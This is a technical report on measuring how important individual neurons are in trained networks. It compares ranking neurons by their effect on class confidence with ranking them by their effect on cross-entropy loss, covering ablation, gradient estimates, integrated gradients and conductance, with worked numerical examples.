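# Measuring the importance of neurons by their contribution to the loss rather than to class confidence

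## What an importance score for a neuron measures

A neuron's importance score measures how much the neuron contributes to the behaviour of a trained neural network. Researchers use these scores mainly for interpretation and pruning. In interpretation, they try to find the neurons behind a particular behaviour. In pruning, they remove neurons or single weights from a trained network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs, usually starting with those that score lowest. Pruning dates from the 1980s, and Vadera and Ameen (2021) counted over 150 studies of it in *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks*. Some pruning methods score a weight by its size, and others by how removing it affects the network's error.

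A neuron can matter because it raises the network's confidence in some class, such as "cat" for a photograph, or because it lowers the network's loss, a measure of error against the true label. Ranking neurons by their effect on confidence can give a different order from ranking them by their effect on loss.

### From activations to loss

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it to produce the neuron's activation. A common function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Image networks also have convolutional layers, where a filter (a small grid of weights) slides over the image and produces a map of activations. We use "unit" to mean either a neuron or a filter.

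The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, the logit. Logits have no natural zero point: as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out, adding 1 to all of them leaves the output unchanged. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For class $c$ with logit $z_c$ it gives

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

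and this probability is the network's class confidence. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, raising one logit lowers the confidence in every other class.

The table below uses five classes of Mars rover photographs from *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations* (Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues, 2022). The logits are invented.

| Class | Logit | Class confidence | Loss if this is the true class |
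|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up rock | 2 | 0.234 | 1.452 |
| Distant landscape | 1 | 0.086 | 2.452 |
| Drill hole | 3 | 0.636 | 0.452 |
| Other rover part | 0 | 0.032 | 3.452 |
| Sun | −1 | 0.012 | 4.452 |

The last column is the cross-entropy loss, also known as the negative log-likelihood. For one example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the correct-class confidence, which is the probability the network gives to the true label. For a data set, it is the average over examples. The loss is zero when the network puts all its confidence on the right class, and it grows without limit as the correct-class confidence approaches zero. The first three columns are the same whatever the photograph really shows, but the loss is 0.452 if it shows a drill hole and 1.452 if it shows a rock.

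The same scheme applies to language models. The classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and in ordinary text the true label is the token that actually follows.

### Removing a unit, and estimating its removal

The most direct way to learn what a unit does is to ablate it, which means replacing its output with zero, or with its average over a data set, and running the network again to see what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero generally has no special meaning for an activation. There is a case for zero with ReLU units, whose output cannot go lower, and Lundstrom and colleagues chose it as their reference value for that reason.

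Suppose one unit adds 1.5 to the drill-hole logit and affects no other logit. Ablating the unit cuts that logit from 3 to 1.5. Confidence in "drill hole" drops from 0.636 to 0.281, and "close-up rock" becomes the top class at 0.463. If the photograph shows a drill hole, the loss rises from 0.452 to 1.270. For a photograph of a rock that produces the same five logits, the ablation lowers the loss from 1.452 to 0.770.

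In this report, a unit's importance is the loss without it minus the loss with it, so a useful unit has a positive score. The unit scores +0.818 on the first photograph and −0.682 on the second. According to Vadera and Ameen, Mozer and Smolensky defined importance this way in 1988. The confidence score is instead the confidence with the unit minus the confidence without it, so it is positive when the unit raises confidence.

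Ablating units one at a time can miss units that matter. If either of two units is enough to produce a behaviour, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where six neurons together promote words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them barely affected the prediction, but removing several at once began to disrupt it.

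Ablation is also slow because it takes a separate run of the network for every unit, and large language models have millions of neurons. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to use an approximation based on the gradient, the rate at which a quantity changes when an activation changes by a tiny amount. Multiplying a unit's activation by the gradient gives a first-order estimate of the effect of ablating the unit to zero, which assumes that the rate stays constant as the activation goes to zero. One backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the gradients for all units. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses the product to estimate how far the probability of the target output would fall if the unit were ablated.

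The rate seldom stays the same. On the drill-hole photograph, the loss falls at a rate of 0.364 per point of the drill-hole logit, measured at the logit's current value. Over 1.5 points this predicts an importance of +0.545, well short of the true +0.818. On the rock photograph the estimate is −0.955 and the true value is −0.682. Both estimates are wrong because the slope at a logit of 3 differs from the slopes between 3 and 1.5. *SInGE* (2022), a paper on pruning, makes this objection to gradient-based scores in general, arguing that a gradient is valid only nearby and that setting a unit abruptly to zero may be too large a step.

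Attribution divides an output among the parts of a network. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines component attribution more broadly, as any scoring of a network's internal parts by their contribution to an output, which includes ablation. Some methods meet a stricter standard, under which the scores of all units in a layer add up to the total change from a reference state, called the baseline. The best known is integrated gradients, which sums gradients along a path from the baseline to the actual activations. Suppose that with the whole layer at zero, the example network gave each class a confidence of 0.2. The units' shares of the drill-hole confidence would then have to sum to 0.436. Their shares of the loss on the drill-hole photograph would have to sum to about −1.16, since the loss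 fell by that much, and reversing the sign of each share would match the convention above. A single share can be negative even when the total is positive, because some units have the opposite effect to the rest.

### Four choices behind every ranking

Ranking units requires choosing a target (the quantity to explain), a way to estimate each unit's effect on it, a way to combine scores over many examples, and a way to treat sign. The next table gives the example unit's scores on the two photographs under several combinations of these choices.

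| Score for the example unit | Drill-hole photograph | Rock photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "drill hole", by ablation | +0.356 | +0.356 | +0.356 |
| Accuracy, by ablation | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Loss, by ablation | +0.818 | −0.682 | +0.068 |
| Loss, first-order estimate | +0.545 | −0.955 | −0.205 |
| Loss, by ablation, ignoring sign | 0.818 | 0.682 | 0.750 |

A dead unit has zero activation on every input, so it scores zero in every row. The example unit ranks above the dead unit by confidence and by exact loss, equal to it by accuracy, and below it by the first-order estimate of the loss.

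The target in the accuracy row is coarse. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) measures each neuron by the test accuracy that remains after its removal, so a unit that helps on one photograph and harms on another can appear unimportant. Continuous targets also differ from one another. A unit that raises all logits equally changes every logit but not the confidence or the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that a unit that adds 2 to a single logit may raise the confidence by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Scores can also differ between two losses. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) ranked the attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in a text) of four language models, once by the loss on the tokens of the final answer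 and once by the loss on the reasoning before it. The rank correlations between the two orders were only 0.12 to 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order.

Small technical choices in estimating importance can change the ranking of neurons even when the target stays the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports gradient-based scores for the neurons of Pythia-1b, a small open language model, first with the gradient passing through the model's other feed-forward layers and then with it blocked there. The two lists shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. The choice therefore matters less for finding a handful of key neurons than for pruning, which depends on the order much further down the list.

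A neuron's score for a whole data set also depends on what the data set contains. If nine photographs in ten showed drill holes, the example unit's average importance for the loss would be +0.668; if nine in ten showed rocks, it would be −0.532. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked neurons separately on the images of each class, and most of the neurons that reached the top 5% for any class did so for only one. Scores can also be combined in ways other than averaging, and in language models they are combined across positions within a text as well as across texts. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* keeps each neuron's highest score over all positions, which favours neurons that matter greatly at one position over those that matter a little at every position.

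Whether to keep a score's sign is the choice that authors most easily make without comment. Shilov and colleagues take absolute values, so a neuron that strongly suppresses the model's prediction ranks as high as one that strongly supports it. This is reasonable for finding the neurons involved in a computation. Absolute values also worked better for pruning in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, where Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) ablated each filter of an image network in turn and then pruned by the results. Removing the filters with the smallest absolute change in loss preserved more accuracy than removing those with the lowest signed change, even though a unit with a negative score does harm and seems like the one to remove first.

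### Why the target comes first

Of the four choices, the target is special because it determines what the other three are used to measure. Confidence shows which answer a unit pushes the network towards, while the loss also takes into account whether that answer is right. The confidence score in the table is +0.356 for both photographs, and it would be the same for a photograph of the sun with those logits. Refining the gradient or using a larger sample cannot recover the missing information, because the true label never enters the calculation. The loss uses the label, so it requires labelled examples, and a wrong label makes a useful unit look harmful.

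The practical effect of this difference is harder to judge and depends partly on the test. Shilov and colleagues scored neurons by their influence on the log-probability of the model's own top prediction, then repeated the procedure with the token that actually came next in the text. Groups of neurons from the first version accounted for part of the model's computation on 9.94% of test prompts, compared with 8.88% for the second. The gap is small, but the test measured only whether a group of neurons preserved the model's own prediction, right or wrong. It did not measure how well each version separated contributions toward the correct token from contributions toward a wrong one, which is all that using the true token adds.

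## Ranking neurons by class confidence

Ablation scores one unit at a time, and the scores for a whole layer may not add up to the layer's total effect. Suppose the logits in the Mars rover example come from a layer of five units, and every logit is zero when all five units are inactive. The example unit and another identical unit each add 1.5 to the drill-hole logit. A third unit adds 2 to the logit for "close-up rock", a fourth adds 1 to "distant landscape", and a fifth subtracts 1 from "sun". Together they produce the gain of 0.436 in drill-hole confidence described earlier. Ablating them one at a time gives scores that sum to 0.525, while integrated gradients gives scores that sum to exactly 0.436.

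### Integrated gradients for an input

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed the method to divide a network's output among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of a photograph. Let $F(x)$ be the output to explain, for instance the confidence in one class. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and moves from it to the real input in a straight line, changing all the pixels together. The attribution to pixel $i$ is the pixel's total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

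$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

A gradient measured only at the real input can miss an effect completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a first-order estimate attributes none of the rise to the input, even though the input alone produced it. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

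### Two versions for a hidden layer

To score hidden units, we split the network at their layer and write $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the layer's activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$ from the input and $G$ computes the output from those activations.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep the straight path through the input and count the part of each pixel's attribution that passes through unit $j$. They call the sum over all pixels the unit's conductance:

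$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In this form the calculation needs the gradient of every unit with respect to every pixel. It scaled so badly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their studies to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. The difference $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate at which pixel $i$ changes with $\alpha$. By the chain rule, multiplying it by $\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ and summing over the pixels gives the rate at which the unit's activation changes, so

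$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Conductance is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path the activations follow as the input changes from a black image to the full image. At each step, a program multiplies the gradient at the unit by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step. It then sums these products over all the steps. One backward pass per step covers every unit in the layer. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje named this form neuron integrated gradients.

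The second version ignores the input's path and scales the activations themselves up from zero in a straight line:

$$A_j(x) = h_j\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}(\alpha h)\,d\alpha .$$

Lundstrom and colleagues used this version for the Mars rover network.

### Why the attributions add up

Both versions satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the change in output between the start and the end of the path. At any point on the path, the output changes at the rate

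$$\frac{dG}{d\alpha} = \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}.$$

Integrating both sides shows that the attributions sum to the output at the end of the path minus the output at the start. The next table lists the attributions of the example's five units along the straight path from zero, with their ablation scores for comparison.

| Unit | Share of drill-hole confidence | Confidence, by ablation | Share of drill-hole logit | Logit share minus mean over classes |
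|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example unit (drill hole +1.5) | +0.341 | +0.356 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Its twin (drill hole +1.5) | +0.341 | +0.356 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Rock unit (rock +2) | −0.210 | −0.162 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Landscape unit (landscape +1) | −0.060 | −0.037 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Sun unit (sun −1) | +0.025 | +0.012 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Total, before rounding | +0.436 | +0.525 | +3 | +2 |

The derivation of completeness does not depend on the path, so the property holds for any path, not only the straight one, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but does not determine how to divide that total.

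Conductance and the version that starts from zero activations can divide class confidence among hidden units quite differently. A black image seldom sets every hidden activation to zero, so conductance usually starts from a different state and its shares add up to a different total. A unit with the same activation for every image has zero conductance, but it can receive a large share on the path from zero. A unit can also have nonzero conductance when its activation ends where it began. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives an example in which the output is the product of two values that both start at zero. The second value rises to 1, then the first rises to 1, then the second falls back to 0. The output ends at zero, and the attributions are +1 for the first value and −1 for the second, even though the second has returned to its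 starting value.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy a short list of desirable axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed that this claim is false, because it relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall and no share is negative. They repaired it by adding an axiom that rules out negative attributions when moving from the baseline to the input cannot lower the output. The repaired theorem covers averages of paths on which no value doubles back, but the path used by conductance may double back. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Dhamdhere and colleagues defend conductance as a natural extension of integrated gradients that does well in tests, and do not claim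 that it is unique.

Reasonable methods can divide credit differently even for a simple function. If the output is the smaller of two activations, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first. Averaging over the orders in which the two could switch on gives each half the credit. Neuron Shapley, a later method that its developers compared with conductance, averages this way. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

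### Tests of conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and ablated them one at a time. The resulting drop in the predicted class's score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.07 with activation alone, and 0.92 with activation times gradient. They discount the last figure, arguing that ablating one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. That is a fair defence of conductance as a way of dividing credit among filters. But someone choosing a single filter to remove needs to predict the drop after ablation, and activation times gradient predicted it better and takes less computation.

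Conductance did better in tests on groups of filters. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's prediction after 3.7 filters on average, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Dhamdhere and colleagues also chose small sets of filters and trained a linear classifier on them to distinguish five kinds of image. With five filters, the classifier's accuracy averaged 68.9% when they chose by conductance and 56.9% when they chose by activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the averages were 87.8% and 84.4%.

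Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje used a different test on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They ablated the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for neuron integrated gradients with ten steps and 255.3 for a single gradient times the change in activation, so integrating along the path did not help. They also tested DeepLIFT, an earlier method from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which passes differences from a reference state backwards through the network. Its error was 145.7, and it took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for neuron integrated gradients. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje warn against generalising from the single gradient's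 good result, because that method can fail badly where the output is flat.

### Pruning ResNet-152 by confidence

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn used conductance to rank the units of ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, for pruning. They trained and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed each unit's conductance for the model's confidence in the correct class, using a black image as the baseline, and averaged it over the training images. They then set units to zero in order of rank and measured accuracy on test images.

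The order of removal made little difference in the dense layer, the second to last in the network, but it mattered a great deal in an early convolutional layer. There, removing the top-ranked units first quickly destroyed accuracy, while removing the bottom-ranked units first generally preserved it better than random removal did. The experiment compared the ranking only with random order, so it does not show whether a ranking by loss would have done better.

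A high rank also does not mean that the network needs the unit. When Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn removed the 1% of units in a convolutional layer with the highest conductance for a photograph of two traffic lights, the confidence fell only from 0.981 to 0.939.

In a second experiment they averaged conductance over the images of a single class, "Lemon". Removing the top units of this ranking first soon cut the network's accuracy on lemons in both layers. When they removed the bottom units first in the dense layer, the network was more accurate on lemons than on the median class, whereas under random removal it was much less accurate on lemons. In the convolutional layer, removing the bottom units first quickly made the network very accurate on lemons, but its accuracy on the median class fell below the level under random removal.

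The gain on lemons may not mean that the network recognises them better. If accuracy means the share of lemon photographs that the network labels "lemon", a network that answered "lemon" to everything would score 100%. Keeping the units that push towards "lemon" could make the network give that answer more often, even for photographs of other things. The drops in accuracy on other classes fit this explanation.

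The Lemon test shows that confidence scores are good at finding the units that support a given class. The sign of the score indicates whether a unit raises or lowers confidence in that class. Dhamdhere and colleagues used about 4,000 sentences to compute the conductance of 256 filters in a network that classifies sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. Almost every filter supported only one sentiment. Activations could not have shown this, because a ReLU unit's activation is never negative, even when the unit lowers the output.

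### Logits and probabilities give different scores

Dhamdhere and colleagues measured each unit's contribution to a logit, whereas Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn measured its contribution to a probability. This choice can change a unit's score from zero to a substantial value. In the table above, the rock unit contributes nothing to the drill-hole logit but lowers the drill-hole confidence by 0.210, because in a softmax, raising one class's logit lowers the probabilities of the others.

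Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derived the relation between the two targets for heat maps of image classifiers, and the same algebra applies to the first-order score of a unit. If $s_k$ is the unit's score for the logit of class $k$, its score for the confidence in class $c$ is

$$p_c\sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,(s_c - s_k).$$

Each rival class counts in proportion to its probability. The formula gives zero to a unit that raises all logits equally.

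Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, regard such equal changes as a reason to distrust logits. Two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities but logits that differ by the same amount for every class, with that amount varying by input. Attributions computed from the logits would then differ too. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by adding the same quantity to every logit of an image classifier, a quantity that depends strongly on one corner of the network's last pooling layer. This badly distorted the heat maps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities.

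Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje deal with this by subtracting a unit's mean contribution over all classes from its contribution to each one. A similar subtraction appears in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). Subtracting the mean gives zero to any unit that contributes equally to every class, and it gives the rock unit a negative score for "drill hole", as it should. But it gives all rival classes equal weight. In the table, the landscape unit scores −0.2 and the sun unit +0.2, although the landscape unit lowers the drill-hole confidence by more than twice as much as the sun unit raises it.

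The main argument for using logits is that probabilities saturate. Cai describes a photograph of an axolotl that a classifier recognised with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The gradient of the probability had almost vanished, and the heat map failed to highlight the animal. Integrated gradients largely avoids this because its path passes through lower probabilities, but completeness still limits the total score that units can share. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje give an example of a network with a single output probability. If one unit adds 50 to the logit and another adds nothing, their shares of the probability are 0.5 and 0. If both add 100, each gets 0.25, so the first unit's score halves even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

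Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for path methods such as integrated gradients, and logits for methods that rely on the gradient at a single point. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the opposite. In its tests, methods that integrate did better with logits, and heat-map methods of the kind Cai studies did better with probabilities. Both works evaluate explanations of images, so neither shows whether logits or probabilities rank hidden units better.

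### Credit for confident mistakes

Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the class that the network predicts. Cai does too, arguing that an explanation should show how the network decided, whether or not it was right. In one of Cai's examples, a classifier mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the heat map for "hammerhead" highlights the shark's tail, which someone debugging the network would want to know.

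The same choice is a problem when the score is meant to measure usefulness. On the rock photograph, the example unit gets a share of +0.341 for supporting the wrong answer. Such errors are common enough to affect a ranking. The version of ResNet-152 that Cai tested classified 78.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so a score based on predicted classes would reward support for a wrong answer on more than a fifth of them.

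Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn avoid this by explaining the model's confidence in the true class. With "close-up rock" as the target, the example unit's share on the rock photograph becomes −0.158.

### What an average hides

Averaging over many images favours units with small, widespread effects. For example, a unit that raises the correct-class confidence by 0.3 on every image of one ImageNet class, and has no effect on the other 999 classes, would have an average score of 0.0003 if the classes were equally common. A unit that adds 0.001 on every image would score more than three times as high. Lundstrom and colleagues make the same point about their Mars rover network, where a low average may come from a neuron that has a strong effect on a few images and no effect on the rest.

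This may explain the result in the dense layer of ResNet-152. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn suggest that importance is spread evenly there, as one might expect with 1,000 classes to distinguish. But the Lemon ranking worked in that layer. The layer's units may differ sharply in which classes they matter for but very little in their average importance over all classes. If so, the overall ranking would barely distinguish between them.

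Scoring neurons separately for each class keeps information that averaging across classes loses, and Lundstrom and colleagues map the attributions of single neurons in this way. Pruning a whole network still requires a single ranking. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose the filters for their linear classifier by taking those with the highest total conductance for any one class, so a filter could be chosen even if it was useful only for that class.

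## Ranking neurons by loss, and how the loss weights examples

Separate scores for each class give 25 numbers per unit in the Mars rover network, one for each pairing of a target class with a true class. To get the single ranking that pruning needs, Lundstrom and colleagues changed the target from class confidence to the cross-entropy loss. A unit's rank is minus its expected attribution to the loss:

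$$R_j = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[\,h_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}\big(\alpha h(x),\,y\big)\,d\alpha\right].$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $L$ is the loss, and the expectation is the average over a labelled data set. The minus sign gives a positive rank to a unit that lowers the loss.

Most of the 25 numbers do not affect this ranking separately. The loss on a photograph depends only on the confidence in its true class, so the ranking does not depend on which wrong classes gained or lost confidence. It does reflect the total effect on the wrong classes, since any confidence a unit adds to the true class is taken from the others.

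Averaging each unit's attribution to the correct-class confidence also gives one number per unit, and Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn ranked the units of ResNet-152 that way. The argument for using the loss instead is that a gain of 0.2 percentage points matters less when the model is already 95% confident in the right class than when it is 50% confident. Raising the confidence from 0.500 to 0.502 lowers the loss by 0.0040, while raising it from 0.950 to 0.952 lowers the loss by 0.0021, a ratio of only 1.9. The difference is much larger at low confidence, where a gain from 0.020 to 0.022 lowers the loss by 0.095, about 45 times as much as the gain at 95%.

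### The factor 1/p

Write $p$ for the correct-class confidence. The loss on one image is $-\ln p$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = -\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_j}.$$

The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the correct-class confidence, $p$, multiplied by $-1/p$. This factor has size 1.05 at a confidence of 0.95, 2 at 0.50, and 20 at 0.05. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) uses the same identity, with gradients taken with respect to the network's weights, to explain why cross-entropy puts more emphasis on difficult examples during training.

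On a single image, $1/p$ is the same for every unit, so switching the target from correct-class confidence to loss multiplies all the first-order scores by the same positive number and doesn't change their signs or order. With exact removal, if the confidence without unit $j$ is $p_{-j}$, the unit's confidence score is $p - p_{-j}$ and its loss score is $\ln p - \ln p_{-j}$. Both scores increase as $p_{-j}$ falls, so they also rank the units in the same order, although the gaps between scores differ.

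The result for exact removal depends on keeping the signs of the scores. Suppose that $p$ is 0.50, that removing unit A lowers it to 0.30, and that removing unit B raises it to 0.75. The confidence scores are +0.20 for A and −0.25 for B, and the loss scores are +0.511 and −0.405. If the units are ranked by absolute value, B ranks first by confidence but A ranks first by loss.

With integrated gradients, switching from confidence to loss can reorder the units on a single image even when the scores keep their signs, because $1/p$ changes along the path as $p$ does. A unit that acts early, while $p$ is low, gets a larger share of the loss than of the confidence. Suppose that, as a black image brightens into a photograph, unit C switches on first and raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.4, and unit D then raises it from 0.4 to 0.7. D adds more to the confidence than C does (0.30 against 0.20), but C reduces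 the loss more (0.693 against 0.560).

The effect is often smaller than this. In the five-unit example from the previous section, the loss shares on the drill-hole photograph are +0.863 for each of the two drill-hole units, −0.490 for the rock unit, −0.153 for the landscape unit and +0.074 for the sun unit. These are between 2.3 and 3.0 times the confidence shares, and the units rank in the same order. The sun unit has the highest ratio because most of its effect comes near the start of the path, before the confidence in "sun" has fallen.

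### How averaging over images changes the order

With gradient scores or exact removal, the two targets rank neurons differently only when we average over images with different values of $p$. For example, a two-class network might be tested on one easy image and one hard image, where unit A affects the output only on the easy image and unit B only on the hard one.

| Unit | Correct-class confidence without the unit | With the unit | Gain in confidence | Reduction in loss |
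|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy image) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.054 |
| B (hard image) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.916 |

Averaged over the two images, A ranks first by confidence, but B ranks first by loss, by a wide margin. It would take 17 easy images for A's total effect on the loss to match B's effect on one hard image. Neither unit changes the accuracy, because the network gets the easy image right and the hard image wrong with or without them.

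A and B differ in how much they change the network's logits as well as in the images they affect. To isolate the effect of the image, we can compare how much the same small change in a logit affects the loss at different values of $p$. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a loss of the form $f(p)$, a change in the correct class's logit has the weight $-f'(p)\,p(1-p)$. The table gives this weight for a two-class network with a sigmoid output, which is equivalent to a two-class softmax. Squared error here means $(1-p)^2$.

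| Correct-class confidence | Weight under confidence, $p(1-p)$ | Weight under cross-entropy, $1-p$ | Weight under squared error, $2p(1-p)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.950 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

A confidence score gives the most weight to uncertain images and equal weight to a confident mistake and a confident success. Cross-entropy gives the confident mistake 19 times the weight of the confident success. Squared error gives the same ratio for these two cases, but its weight peaks at $p = 1/3$ and falls towards zero for worse mistakes. Squared error also gives almost no weight to images that the network already classifies well, a weakness that Mozer and Smolensky had to work around in 1988.

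Papers disagree about whether maximising confidence weights all examples equally. Zhang and Sabuncu study mean absolute error, which equals $2 - 2p$ for a softmax network, so minimising it maximises the correct-class confidence $p$. They say that this loss treats every example equally because its gradient lacks the factor $1/p$. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, reject this because the loss emphasises examples with $p$ near 0.5 at the logits. Both claims are correct, the first for the gradient with respect to $p$ and the second for the gradient with respect to the logits. The second is more relevant to ranking units, since a unit can change the confidence only by changing the logits.

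The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit has size $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. A unit that adds 1.5 to one logit can therefore change the loss on an image by at most 1.5, however badly the network does on it. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that a confidently mislabelled example produces an arbitrarily large gradient, but this applies to the gradient with respect to $p$, whose size $1/p$ has no upper limit, and not to the gradient with respect to the logit.

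Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, ablated every filter of ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, and measured each filter's effect on accuracy and loss across the ImageNet validation images. The 10% of images that activated a filter most accounted for about 31% of its total effect, ignoring sign. A ranking that scored filters only on those images would therefore miss most of their effect.

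### Credit along the path

Completeness determines the total credit that a layer's units receive for each image. Suppose the correct-class confidence is 0.2 at every image's baseline.

| Correct-class confidence on the image | Total confidence credit | Total loss credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.75 | +1.56 |
| 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.92 |
| 0.02 | −0.18 | −2.30 |

The loss credit is the loss at the baseline minus the loss on the image. (Lundstrom and colleagues print the sum rule for attributions with its two terms swapped, but their definition of rank works only with the order used here.)

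These totals only partly fit the argument for using the loss, which concerns a small gain at the image's final confidence. Integrated gradients applies the factor $1/p$ at every confidence along the path, and an image that ends at 0.95 passes through 0.2 and 0.5 on the way. Neurons therefore still receive more total credit for the well-classified image than for the uncertain one, although using the loss reduces the ratio from 2.5 to 1.7.

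The larger change is in the last row, for the misclassified image. Under confidence, it subtracts less than a quarter of the credit that the best image adds, but under the loss it subtracts about one and a half times what the best image adds. An image's total in this example cannot exceed +1.61, the value for perfect confidence, but it can be arbitrarily negative. A few images can therefore greatly lower the rank of units that lead the network into confident mistakes.

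### Wrong labels

Emphasis on confident mistakes is desirable only if the labels are right, because a network that confidently recognises what a mislabelled image really shows is scored as confidently wrong. Suppose that a unit in a two-class network raises the confidence in the real class from 0.90 to 0.95 on every image. If the label is correct, the unit's importance for the loss is +0.054. If the label is wrong, the unit lowers the confidence in the labelled class from 0.10 to 0.05, and its importance is −0.693. Its average importance becomes negative once about 7.2% of the labels are wrong. If importance is measured by correct-class confidence instead, the two values are +0.05 and −0.05, so the average stays positive until half the labels are wrong.

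The damage depends on whether the network was trained on the wrong labels. Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 40% of the training images wrong labels. The network trained with cross-entropy learned to reproduce the wrong label on 75.0% of those images. $p$ is high on these memorised images, so they no longer look like mistakes. Ranking units on the same training data would favour the units that store the wrong labels, with either target. The calculation above applies to images the network has not memorised.

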